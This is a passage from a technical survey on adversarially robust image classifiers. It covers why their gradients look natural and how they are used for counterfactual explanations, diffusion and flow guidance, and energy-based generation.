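With p = 2, a value with twice the gradient moves twice as far. With p = 1.5, it moves four times as far, so more of the change goes to values with large gradients. As p approaches 1, nearly all of the change goes to the few values with the largest gradients.

Boreiko and colleagues chose p = 1.5. PGD is awkward here because nobody has an efficient way to project an image back into an ℓ1.5 budget. They used a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm instead:

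1. Compute the gradient of log p(t | x) at the current image.
2. Find the allowed image s that would score highest if the gradient stayed the same everywhere.
3. Move part of the way from the current image towards s.
4. Repeat, adapting how far to move to the number of steps left.

The current image and s are both within the budget, as is every image on the straight line between them, so the search never needs a projection.

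One study compared three limits using a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to resist several kinds of attack. Eighteen machine learning researchers reviewed counterfactuals for 94 targets and marked which were realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes.

| Limit | Budget | Realistic | Meaningful | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 400 | 23.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
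| ℓ1.5 | 50 | 38.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 33.8% | 64.0% | 41.5% |

The ℓ1 pictures often had single pixels in extreme colours. The ℓ1.5 pictures did somewhat better than the ℓ2 pictures on realism and subtlety and about equally well on meaning. This advantage depends partly on the fine-tuning. Averaged over ordinary and unusual photographs, ℓ1.5 had a better FID than ℓ2 with the fine-tuned network (14.8 against 15.5) but a worse one with the original network (16.4 against 15.6). Participants mostly did not find even the best method's pictures realistic, a weaker result than the selected examples in such papers suggest. Boreiko and colleagues say, however, that their main aim is to explain the classifier, not to make the best-looking images.

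Their most useful result was finding that the robust network had learned to associate watermarks with the class "granny smith", a green apple. When they pushed photographs towards this class, the search added something like a watermark. ImageNet's training photographs of these apples had a bias that linked watermarks to the class. The finding also held for other ImageNet classifiers. High accuracy on test photographs would not reveal this fault, because test photographs collected in the same way are likely to have the same bias.

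### Explaining standard classifiers

These methods explain only robust classifiers, but most classifiers in use are standard. Finding that a robust network relies on a watermark is a reason to check whether a standard one does too, though the standard network may also rely on other features.

Augustin, Boreiko and two colleagues tried to extend the method to any ImageNet classifier in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). Their method, DVCE, edits the image with a diffusion model, which keeps it realistic, and adds a classifier's gradient at each denoising step. A standard classifier's gradient is still so noisy that DVCE also uses the gradient of a robust classifier. If the angle between the two gradients exceeds a set limit, DVCE projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the standard one, which gives the closest direction within that limit.

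*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) objects that the result then depends heavily on the robust classifier. In an experiment with 100 images, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases, so DVCE almost always used the projection. In a space with so many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. If the gradients are 90° apart and the limit is 60°, DVCE's direction is 60° from the gradient of the classifier it is meant to explain, but only 30° from the gradient of the robust one. The objection therefore seems right. A watermark in such a picture could come from the standard classifier, the robust classifier or the diffusion model.

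Generative models also allow changes that are simple to describe but affect many pixels, such as turning blond hair brown. Counting changed pixels is a poor measure of such edits. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) instead runs both images through a separate encoder, takes the difference Δ between the two representations, and computes

( √d − ‖Δ‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 )

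where d is the number of components. The result is 1 if a single component changes and 0 if all of them change equally. Whether a high value means a simple change to a person depends on whether the encoder's components correspond to things people would name.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, published in January 2026, gives the robust network a different job. Its gradient no longer guides the search towards the target class. The network only measures how different two images are. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface, like a flight route on a globe, and here the robust network's activations determine what counts as short. The images come from StyleGAN, a generator that turns a short vector z into a picture g(z). A path is a list of vectors z₀ to z_T, and its cost is

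E = ½ · Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ / δt) · ‖ hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ)) ‖²

where hₖ gives the activations of layer k of the robust network, wₖ adjusts for the size of the layer, and δt = 1/T. The cost is low if the path is short and its steps are even. The search has two phases:

1. Put the original photograph at one end and any photograph of the target class at the other. Hold both ends fixed and adjust the pictures in between to lower E.
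2. Release the far end and add the loss of the classifier to be explained, with a weight that grows over time. At intervals, cut the path off at the picture nearest the original that the classifier still assigns to the target class.

The method can use a standard classifier. The experiments compared it with earlier methods that also search among a generator's vectors. The table gives results for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. LPIPS measures the distance between images using a network's activations, and the robust version uses a robust network.

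| Search | FID | LPIPS from original | Robust LPIPS from original | Reached target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class loss alone | 23.5 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 92% |
| Class loss and pixel distance | 18.5 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 98% |
| Class loss, with distances from the standard classifier's features | 12.7 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 94% |
| Robust perceptual geodesics | 8.3 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 95% |

The search that penalises pixel distance stayed closer to the original in pixels (0.73 against 1.14 in ℓ2) and reached the target class slightly more often. But its pictures often looked wrong or barely changed, as adversarial examples do. The geodesics came first on the ordinary FID and LPIPS as well as on the robust measures. The robust measures use a different robust network from the one in the search, which reduces the risk that they favour a method that minimises a robust distance.

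Making the explained classifier robust also helped. In a separate comparison, it lowered the FID of the search that used only class loss from 25.4 to 13.2, while the geodesic method scored 8.5 with a standard classifier. Part of the remaining gap may be because the geodesic method starts with a real photograph of the target class, while the other methods have only the original image.

That starting point also brings back the problem with DVCE. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by blue sky. The path from a zebra initially ends at a real horse, so the finished picture might show a horse under a blue sky without revealing whether the classifier relied on the horse or the sky. Shortening the path should remove unnecessary changes, but the generator and the robust network determine which changes count as small. The method is good evidence that robust features measure visual similarity well,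 but weaker evidence about why a particular standard classifier made its decision.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Outside explanation, it doesn't matter which network deserves credit for a picture as long as the picture is good. A diffusion model works on a series of images that mix a picture x₀ with noise:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · noise

Generation starts from pure noise, where α_t is 0, and removes noise until α_t is 1. Classifier guidance steers this process towards a class y by adding a classifier's gradient to the score that the diffusion model estimates:

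∇ log p(x_t) + s · ∇ log p(y | x_t, t)

With s = 1, the sum equals the score for images of class y, by Bayes' rule. A larger s makes the images more typical of the class but less varied. The classifier has to work on noisy images, so it also takes the time t as input, which indicates the noise level.

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance with a standard classifier trained on noisy images. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, give several reasons to distrust that classifier's gradients. One is a proof that training does not determine the logits' gradients, because adding any function g(x) to all the logits changes each gradient by ∇g(x) without changing the probabilities or the loss. The proof is correct, but it does not apply to guidance, which uses the gradient of the log-probability. That gradient stays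 the same because the probabilities stay the same for every image.

They also give two better reasons. Training rewards correct labels but does not directly measure the slope of the probabilities between training images. Repeated steps along a standard classifier's gradient also resemble an adversarial attack, and the effect could carry over to the Inception network used to compute FID, improving the score without improving the images.

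An ordinary robust classifier would not help, because it has never seen heavily noisy images. Kawar and colleagues therefore trained a new one on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels:

1. Take a training image and a random time t, and add the corresponding amount of noise.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven PGD steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
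4. Train the classifier to give the attacked image its true label.

Stopping early matters because noise already makes many images hard to classify, and a full attack on top of it could overwhelm the network at the start of training. With early stopping, images that the network already misclassifies receive no attack, and the attacks become stronger as the network improves.

Each classifier guided the same diffusion model, which already received the class label, in generating 50,000 images. Precision estimates the share of generated images that lie among the real ones, and recall estimates the share of real images that lie among the generated ones.

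| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from guidance itself, and making the classifier robust adds only 0.12. The robust classifier's recall is lower partly because each classifier used its best guidance strength (s = 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the standard one). With s = 1 for both, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). On CIFAR-10, the best FIDs were almost the same, at 7.58 and 7.62.

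Because of the doubts about FID, they also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each made with the same class and the same random noise. Participants chose the image that was more realistic and better matched the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the standard one, and the rest had no preference. By majority vote, the robust classifier was preferred in 61.5% of pairs and the standard one in 31.5%. The preference is clear but moderate, probably in part because the standard classifier had also trained on noisy images, which Kaur and colleagues' work suggests already makes gradients somewhat more meaningful to people.

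Diffusion models can also be guided without a classifier. Classifier-free guidance replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between the diffusion model's scores with and without the class label, a difference that Ganz and colleagues used as a training target. Kawar and colleagues argue that a separate classifier is still more flexible, because one can add classes without retraining the diffusion model, or combine the gradients of several classes in one picture. They also suggest getting better gradients from networks such as CLIP to guide text-to-image generation.

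### Correcting a flow model

In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (November 2026), Bojan, Sellam and colleagues use a robust classifier whose classes are not kinds of object. They work with flow models, which learn a velocity for every image and time and generate a picture by starting from noise and following those velocities. The learned velocities are slightly wrong, so the flow ends near the real images but not exactly among them.

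Their method runs the flow backwards from real photographs to get in-between images from which the same imperfect flow, run forwards, would lead back to the photographs. A classifier learns to distinguish these images from the in-between images of ordinary generation. During generation, a step along the classifier's gradient pushes the current image towards those obtained from photographs.

Bojan and colleagues trained the classifier adversarially. They also put a little noise on a backward image and added a training term that favored gradients that pointed in the direction that removes it. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable, and extra correction steps helped inconsistently. Without the added term, the gradients were too small for extra steps to help.

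They also trained a score model to make the same corrections. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for one flow model. Evaluations are the number of times the sampler runs a network, and a classifier correction counts as two because it needs a backward pass.

| Method | Corrections | Evaluations | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow alone | 0 | 40 | 4.34 |
| Flow alone | 0 | 52 | 3.59 |
| Flow alone | 0 | 60 | 3.47 |
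| With robust classifier | 1 | 42 | 3.57 |
| With robust classifier | 5 | 50 | 3.47 |
| With score model | 1 | 41 | 3.45 |
| With score model | 11 | 51 | 3.37 |

The classifier improved the flow model's FID from 4.34 to 3.47, but the flow model alone also reached 3.47 with ten more evaluations than the corrected version used. On a second flow model, five corrections by the classifier gave an FID of 3.62 with 50 evaluations, while the flow model alone reached 3.60 with 52. The score model did better on both flow models, and Bojan and colleagues chose it for their larger ImageNet experiment.

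The added gradient term makes the classifier resemble a score model, which also learns to point from a noisy image back to the clean one. A robust classifier's gradient can therefore substitute for the score to some extent, but a network trained to estimate the score directly worked better and needed half as much computation per correction.

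## Why robust training aligns gradients with natural images

Adversarial training under an ℓ2 limit treats all directions in pixel space alike, yet the trained network's gradients resemble the directions in which natural images vary. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju propose an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Natural images fill a tiny part of pixel space, so most small changes to a photograph lead away from natural images. A classifier can become insensitive to those changes without losing much accuracy, and the remaining gradient then points towards other natural images.

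### Changes along the data manifold and off it

Natural images lie in a thin region of pixel space called the data manifold, which resembles the surface of a globe in three-dimensional space. From any point on the globe, a short step north or east stays on the surface, while a step straight up leaves it. The directions that stay on the surface form the tangent space at that point. For a photograph of a dog, dimming the light slightly is an on-manifold change, while adding static is an off-manifold change.

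Any change u splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part at right angles to it, and so does the input gradient ∇f of a classifier's output f. Srinivas and colleagues define two ratios at an image x. Relative off-manifold robustness compares the effect of the off-manifold part of some random noise with the effect of all of it:

ρ₁ = E[ ( f(x + u_off) − f(x) )² ] / E[ ( f(x + u) − f(x) )² ]

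On-manifold gradient alignment is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold:

ρ₂ = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

In both cases lower is better. If ρ₂ is 0, the whole gradient lies in the tangent space.

Their Theorem 1 states that the two ratios are equal when u is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ close to zero. The proof replaces f by its first-order Taylor approximation:

f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f · u

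The average of (∇f · u)² over the noise is σ²‖∇f‖². With only the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖². The σ² cancels in the ratio of these averages, leaving ρ₂. With larger noise, the result also depends on the manifold's curvature, because a long straight step off a curved surface can land back on it elsewhere.

This holds for any smooth function, robust or not, so it doesn't by itself explain why gradients look natural. But it reduces that question to an easier one: why robust networks respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.

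The idea that adversarial training confines gradients to the manifold is older. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, supported it by showing that the adversarial examples of robust networks lie closer to the manifold than those of standard networks. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the gradients directly. They used 32-by-32-pixel images of digits from a generator controlled by 10 numbers, so they could compute the tangent space exactly. The on-manifold part was 0.31 times as long as the whole gradient for a standard network and 0.68 times as long for a robust one, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Because ρ₂ uses squared lengths, these figures correspond to ρ₂ values of roughly 0.90 and 0.54, so even the robust network's gradient was more off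 the manifold than on it by this measure.

When participants compared two gradient-based maps of the same digit, they judged the map with the larger on-manifold share to be more structured 315 times and the other map 143 times. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier. Lying along the manifold is therefore not sufficient for a gradient to explain a decision, though it is necessary.

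### An example with two inputs

Suppose images have only two pixels and the second is always 0. One class consists of the point (1, 0), with label +1, and the other of the point (−1, 0), with label −1. The manifold is the horizontal axis. A linear classifier computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and its gradient is (w₁, w₂) everywhere. The squared error on both points is (w₁ − 1)², which does not contain w₂. Ordinary training therefore sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at whatever random value it started with.

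If w₂ = 3, the change (−0.1, −0.3) lowers the first point's score from 1 to 0, which moves the point onto the decision boundary. This change is only 0.32 long, although the two classes are 2 apart, and it points mostly off the manifold. If w₂ = 0, the shortest change that reaches the boundary has length 1 and points straight towards the other class.

Now add a penalty on the squared gradient:

(w₁ − 1)² + λ( w₁² + w₂² )

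The minimum is at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0. The penalty treats both weights the same, but only w₁ affects the error. With λ = 0.1, w₁ falls slightly, to 0.91, while w₂ falls to 0. Shrinking w₁ substantially takes a much larger penalty, such as λ = 9, which reduces it to 0.1. Adversarial training works in a similar way. The worst change of length ε lowers the true label's score by ε√(w₁² + w₂²), so a nonzero w₂ increases the worst-case loss without improving the fit.

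Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for small neural networks. If all the training data lie in a flat subspace, training never changes the part of the first layer's weights that is perpendicular to it. With m neurons, of which k are active for a given input, and with ℓ of the d input dimensions off the subspace, the off-subspace gradient very probably has a length of at least

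√( kℓ / (2md) )

If half the neurons are active and nine tenths of the dimensions are off the subspace, that is about 0.47. This is large for inputs whose length grows with √d. Under further conditions, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small off-subspace change flips the label. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared weights, multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. After T steps, the leftover part has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

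They also trained three-layer networks on digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Starting the first layer with smaller weights made the networks more resistant to off-subspace attacks and had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, as the theory predicts. They leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Leftover weights can't be the only reason real classifiers are easy to fool, since standard networks are still easy to fool even though people usually train them with some weight decay.

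### The same argument for a deep network

The two parts of the gradient are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up. Srinivas and colleagues use this to split the objective of training with a gradient penalty:

E[ L(f(x), y) + λ‖∇f_on‖² ] + λ·E[ ‖∇f_off‖² ]

A classifier that tells cats from dogs has to change its output somewhere between pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. If natural images connect the two, shrinking the on-manifold gradient too far makes the classifier less accurate. The loss on natural images does not depend directly on the off-manifold gradient, so training can reduce that part freely. If this argument is right, making a classifier robust to on-manifold changes should also reduce its accuracy.

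The argument is informal. It assumes that training can adjust the two parts separately, but in a deep network the same weights produce both. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that robust training must have this effect.

The manifold explanation is also in tension with the work of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. Real images vary slightly in very many directions rather than lying exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Melamed and colleagues found that even 216 directions capture only 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. A direction with little variation can still help predict the label, as the fragile direction did in the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues. If an estimate of the manifold leaves out such directions, they count as off-manifold, and shrinking the gradient along them reduces accuracy. The two accounts are compatible if robust training removes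 useless sensitivity without reducing accuracy, but also removes some useful sensitivity.

### Signal and distractor

Pointing along the manifold is not the same as pointing at the object. Changing the grass behind a dog into different grass is an on-manifold change too. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. For an image x, a mask m(x) is 1 for signal pixels and 0 for the rest:

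x = x ⊙ m(x) + x ⊙ (1 − m(x))

The distractor has to be independent of the label, and the mask has to be as small as possible. This definition depends on the data, not on what people consider relevant. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) uses such masks as the correct answers for testing explanation methods. It counts sand or grass as signal when they help predict the label. By the same rule, the watermarks on ImageNet's green apples are signal.

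Theorem 2 concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, the best one possible, which knows the exact probability of every image for every class. By Bayes' rule, and assuming equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each gradient on the right is the score of one class. If all these scores lie in the tangent space, so does their weighted sum. The distractor part is the same for every class, and the weights p(j | x) add up to 1, so subtracting the average removes it and leaves the ideal gradient entirely in the signal.

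A two-variable example shows the cancellation. Let x₁ be normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let x₂ be normally distributed around 0 for both, all with variance 1. At the point (0, 0.5), the scores of the two classes are (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Both classes are equally likely there, so the average score is (0, −0.5). Subtracting it from the first class's score leaves (1, 0), which has no component along the distractor x₂.

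The theorem assumes that every class's score lies along one shared manifold. Suppose instead that two classes lie on separate, parallel lines. The best classifier is then undefined away from the lines, because no image of either class exists there. Srinivas and colleagues generally handle this problem by adding a little noise to the data. But here, with noise added, the ideal gradient points straight from one line to the other, which is off-manifold for both classes. The theorem does not settle whether natural images of cats and dogs are more like one connected surface or separate ones, which is an empirical question.

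Many tasks also have no distractor in this sense. Plain MNIST images contain only the digit. When a task has many varied classes, almost any background helps predict the label, so the whole image is signal and even the ideal gradient may highlight all of it. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is probably close to this case, yet robust ImageNet classifiers generate some of the best images.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the distinction on a task where they knew which part of each image determined the label. They placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, much as Shah and colleagues had added a square, and then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

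### Three regimes of robustness

Their main experiments used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with one of four methods, each at many strengths:

- a penalty on the squared input gradient
- a penalty on how much the output changes when noise is added to the image
- training on noisy images, the kind of training behind randomised smoothing
- ℓ2 adversarial training

To estimate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. Varying each number slightly gives 128 tangent directions at each image, out of 3,072. They then added random on-manifold and off-manifold changes of equal length and measured how far the classifier's output moved.

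They also needed a stand-in for the ideal gradient, which nobody can compute. They used the score estimated by a diffusion model:

( D(x, σ) − x ) / σ²

D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ. To compare the classifier's gradient with this score, they used LPIPS, the measure of image distance based on a network's activations. The gradient training methods gave similar curves, with three regimes:

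| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity of gradients to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Still high | Still fairly high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy fell too, as the argument had predicted. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that robustness benchmarks should distinguish between the two kinds of change, and that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes optimal one. For example, a classifier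 should not still answer "cat" after an image of a cat has been changed into one of a dog.

The same pattern appears with several training methods, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the details of adversarial attacks. But a network can be equally sensitive to on-manifold and off-manifold changes even if most of its gradient points off the manifold. Only 128 directions are on-manifold and 2,944 are off-manifold, so a random off-manifold change is spread over many more directions. For small changes, sensitivity is equal when 96% of the squared gradient points off the manifold, the same share as for a gradient in a random direction. Networks in the middle regime have a larger on-manifold share than that, but the comparison does not show that most of their gradient lies along the manifold.

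The diffusion model's score is also an imperfect stand-in, because it includes the distractor, which the ideal classifier's gradient leaves out. A gradient that highlighted only the object might therefore match the score less well than one that also followed the background. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score for images of any class. As Kawar and colleagues' proof implies, adding the same function to every logit changes that sum without changing any probability, so Theorem 2 doesn't determine it. Using one class at a time gave similar results, but a single logit can be changed in the same way. The theory therefore only partly explains the similarity found in robust networks. Interpreting a classifier's logits as an energy gives another reason to expect it.

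### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave an earlier account that needs no manifold. They define a classifier's robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest image with a different label. They define alignment as

α(x) = | x · ∇f(x) | / ‖∇f(x)‖

The alignment between an image x and the classifier's gradient g at that image is |g · x| / ‖g‖. For images of a given norm, alignment is largest when the gradient looks like the image or its negative. A linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x has gradient w, so its alignment equals the distance from x to the decision boundary, |w · x| / ‖w‖. A robust linear classifier must therefore have a gradient that resembles its inputs.

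The two-input example fits both accounts. With weights (1, 3), the alignment at the point (1, 0) is 0.32, and the change that reached the boundary has the same length. The off-manifold weight makes the gradient longer without affecting the score of any real input, so removing it raises both robustness and alignment to 1.

Networks built from ReLUs are linear in small regions but have added constants, or biases. For these, Etmann and colleagues prove that an estimate of the distance to the boundary is at most

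α†(x) + |β†| / ‖g†‖

where g† is the gradient of the difference between the top class's score and its closest rival's, α† is the alignment of that gradient, and β† is the contribution of the biases. When the second term is small, high robustness forces high alignment. The reverse does not follow, because the formula is only an upper limit on robustness.

They tested this by training networks with increasing penalties on the loss gradient. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's median alignment rose with its median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the biases began to matter more. Within a single network, the more robust images also had higher alignment on MNIST, but there was no visible relationship between the two on ImageNet.

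That last result is evidence against the simple version of the account. On ImageNet, x · ∇f(x) also had a median near zero, so the gradient resembled the negative of the image about as often as the image itself. Because α ignores the sign, a higher median α means only that these products were spread further from zero. The measure also depends on the choice of colour scale, and black areas of an image affect it only through the length of the gradient. The linear case explains why robustness and resemblance should be related, but the manifold account better fits what people see, because it allows a gradient to show a plausible change to the image instead of a copy of it.

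### What a penalty selects

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a more precise result for networks with one hidden layer. They study a close relative of adversarial training, combined with weight decay. As the numbers of training images and neurons grow and the training budget shrinks to zero at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that minimises

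E[ ‖∇f(x)‖\* ] + α · (complexity of f)

among all those with the lowest possible loss. The norm ‖·‖\* depends on the attack. For ℓ2 attacks it is the ordinary length of the gradient, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

A penalty on that sum favours gradients with many zeros. Suppose x₁ equals the label and x₂ is half the label. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both give the right score, but the second pair has a smaller length (0.89 against 1) and a larger sum (1.2 against 1). Training against an ℓ2 attack therefore favours using both inputs, while training against an ℓ∞ attack favours using only the stronger one. This explains why the gradient maps of ℓ∞-trained networks look sparse. Lunk and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that adversarial training makes them sparser.

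As in the example with two inputs, the penalty determines which classifier is selected when several minimize the loss equally well. But Lunk and colleagues assume that every point in the input space has some chance of being a real image, which rules out off-manifold directions. Under this assumption, only one classifier minimizes the cross-entropy loss, so the penalty doesn't affect which classifier is selected in the limit. It does matter for other losses, such as the absolute difference between output and label, in regions where both classes are equally likely. The theorem therefore supports the reasoning of Srinivas and colleagues, but it doesn't cover the off-manifold directions that their explanation depends on.

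### Away from natural images

The manifold account describes the gradient at a natural image. Generating an image takes many steps, and after the first few the image may no longer be natural. Theorem 1 does not give the gradient's direction once that happens.

*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) covers part of this gap. The researchers study classifiers that guide diffusion models. These classifiers work on noisy images, and the noise spreads the data over all of pixel space. They ask when a classifier with nearly correct probabilities also has nearly correct gradients, which is not guaranteed in general. Adding the ripple 0.001 · sin(x / 0.00001) to a log-probability changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 100. Sahu and colleagues construct classifiers with such ripples whose probabilities approach the correct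 values while their gradient errors grow without limit.

If the classifier is smooth enough, this can't happen. When the average KL divergence between its probabilities and the true ones is ε², the mean squared error of its gradient is at most about dε, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of pixel values. No better general bound is possible. The bound gives a reason, which doesn't depend on a manifold, why an accurate and smooth classifier should have meaningful gradients and why an excessively robust one, which is smooth but inaccurate, should not. Because the bound grows with d, it is a weak guarantee for large photographs.

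A robust network's gradients can stay meaningful through a long search. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines searches that try to reconstruct people's faces from a trained network. With adversarially trained networks, the gradients traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face at every stage shown. But when Salvatore and colleagues started from uniform noise, which is very far from any natural image, they mostly got more noise, even with robust networks. A network trained to resist small changes to photographs has not been trained on images like these, so the manifold account gives no reason to expect its gradients there to lead back to natural images.

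## Reading a classifier as a model of its images, and training it to generate

The manifold account sorts images into natural and unnatural ones. One can also read a classifier's scores as a ranking of all possible images by probability. If the ranking were right, repeatedly changing an image to move it up the ranking would turn almost any starting image into a natural picture. Several groups have used this reading to explain why robust classifiers can generate images, and then to train classifiers that generate better ones.

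### The energy in a set of class scores

An energy-based model gives each image x a number E(x), its energy, and treats images with lower energy as more probable. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial from December, write this as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible images, which makes the probabilities total 1. Nobody can compute Z for photographs, but it is the same for every image, so it cancels when two images are compared. If one image's energy is 5 lower than another's, the model assigns it e⁵, or about 148, times the probability. Z also has no effect on the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the image, so the negative gradient of the energy is the model's estimate of the score of the data distribution.

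Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that every ordinary classifier already contains such a model. Write f_y(x) for the class score of label y. They define the energy of an image and a label together, the joint energy, as minus the class score:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

The probability of the image with that label is then exp(f_y(x)) / Z. Adding this up over all labels gives the probability of the image alone, which corresponds to the image energy

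E(x) = −log Σₖ exp( f_k(x) )

Dividing the first probability by the second cancels Z and gives back the softmax, so this reading changes none of the classifier's predictions.

Ordinary training, however, does not determine the image energy. Suppose a network with two classes gives one photograph the scores (2, 0) and another the scores (7, 5). In both cases the first class has a probability of 0.88 and the loss is the same. But the image energies are about −2.13 and −7.13, so on this reading the network treats the second photograph as 148 times as probable as the first. In terms of energies, the cross-entropy loss is

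L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Adding 5 to every score lowers both energies by 5 and doesn't change the difference between them, so the loss doesn't reward a network for giving photographs a low image energy or noise a high one.

### Gradients that labels don't determine

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function g(x) to all the class scores changes their input gradients but not the predictions. For example, if g is ten times the brightness of the top left corner, the gradient map of every class score will highlight that corner, even if the corner has no influence on the label. Kawar and colleagues later used the same point in their argument about guidance.

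The freedom also affects pictures made by raising a class score, because

f_y(x) = log p(y | x) − E(x)

Lowering the cross-entropy loss raises only log p(y | x). Raising the class score also lowers the image energy. Kaur and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that raising the score gives better pictures. The improvement must come from the image energy, which plays no part in the classifier's choice of label, so these pictures are less direct evidence of how the classifier decides.

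If the gradients of class scores could be anything, why do they often look meaningful? Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that they do so when the model of images hidden in the scores resembles the real distribution. To test this, they trained CIFAR-100 networks with an extra term that brings the two closer, a method called score matching. It doesn't need Z, because it works on gradients. For each real image it minimises

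(sum of the second derivatives of f_y) + ½‖∇f_y‖²

This rewards a score that peaks at real images, where its gradient is zero and its second derivatives are negative. They also trained one network with the goal for the second derivatives reversed, and another with a plain penalty on the squared gradient. Then they generated images from random starting points by raising a class score, and used a separately trained network to label the results.

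| Training | Accuracy on real images | Separate network's accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The standard network's hidden model gave noisy images a higher probability than real ones. Score matching improved this and made the gradient maps look clearer, but none of the generated images looked realistic. The gradient penalty beat score matching on generated images, although it contains no term for the peaks. The experiment therefore gives clearer support for linking better gradients to smooth scores than to accurate probabilities.

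### Fitting the energy to images

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the image energy directly. They called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM, and split its objective in two:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The usual classification loss takes care of the first term. To increase the second, each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model itself considers probable. One finds those images by a search that repeats

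x ← x − (α/2)·∇E(x) + random noise

This procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), resembles PGD with added noise. JEM ran 20 steps of it before each weight update, usually continuing from one of 10,000 stored images and occasionally restarting from random pixels. Enough steps with enough noise would in theory produce fair samples from the model, but Grathwohl and colleagues used much less noise than the theory requires because it made training faster.

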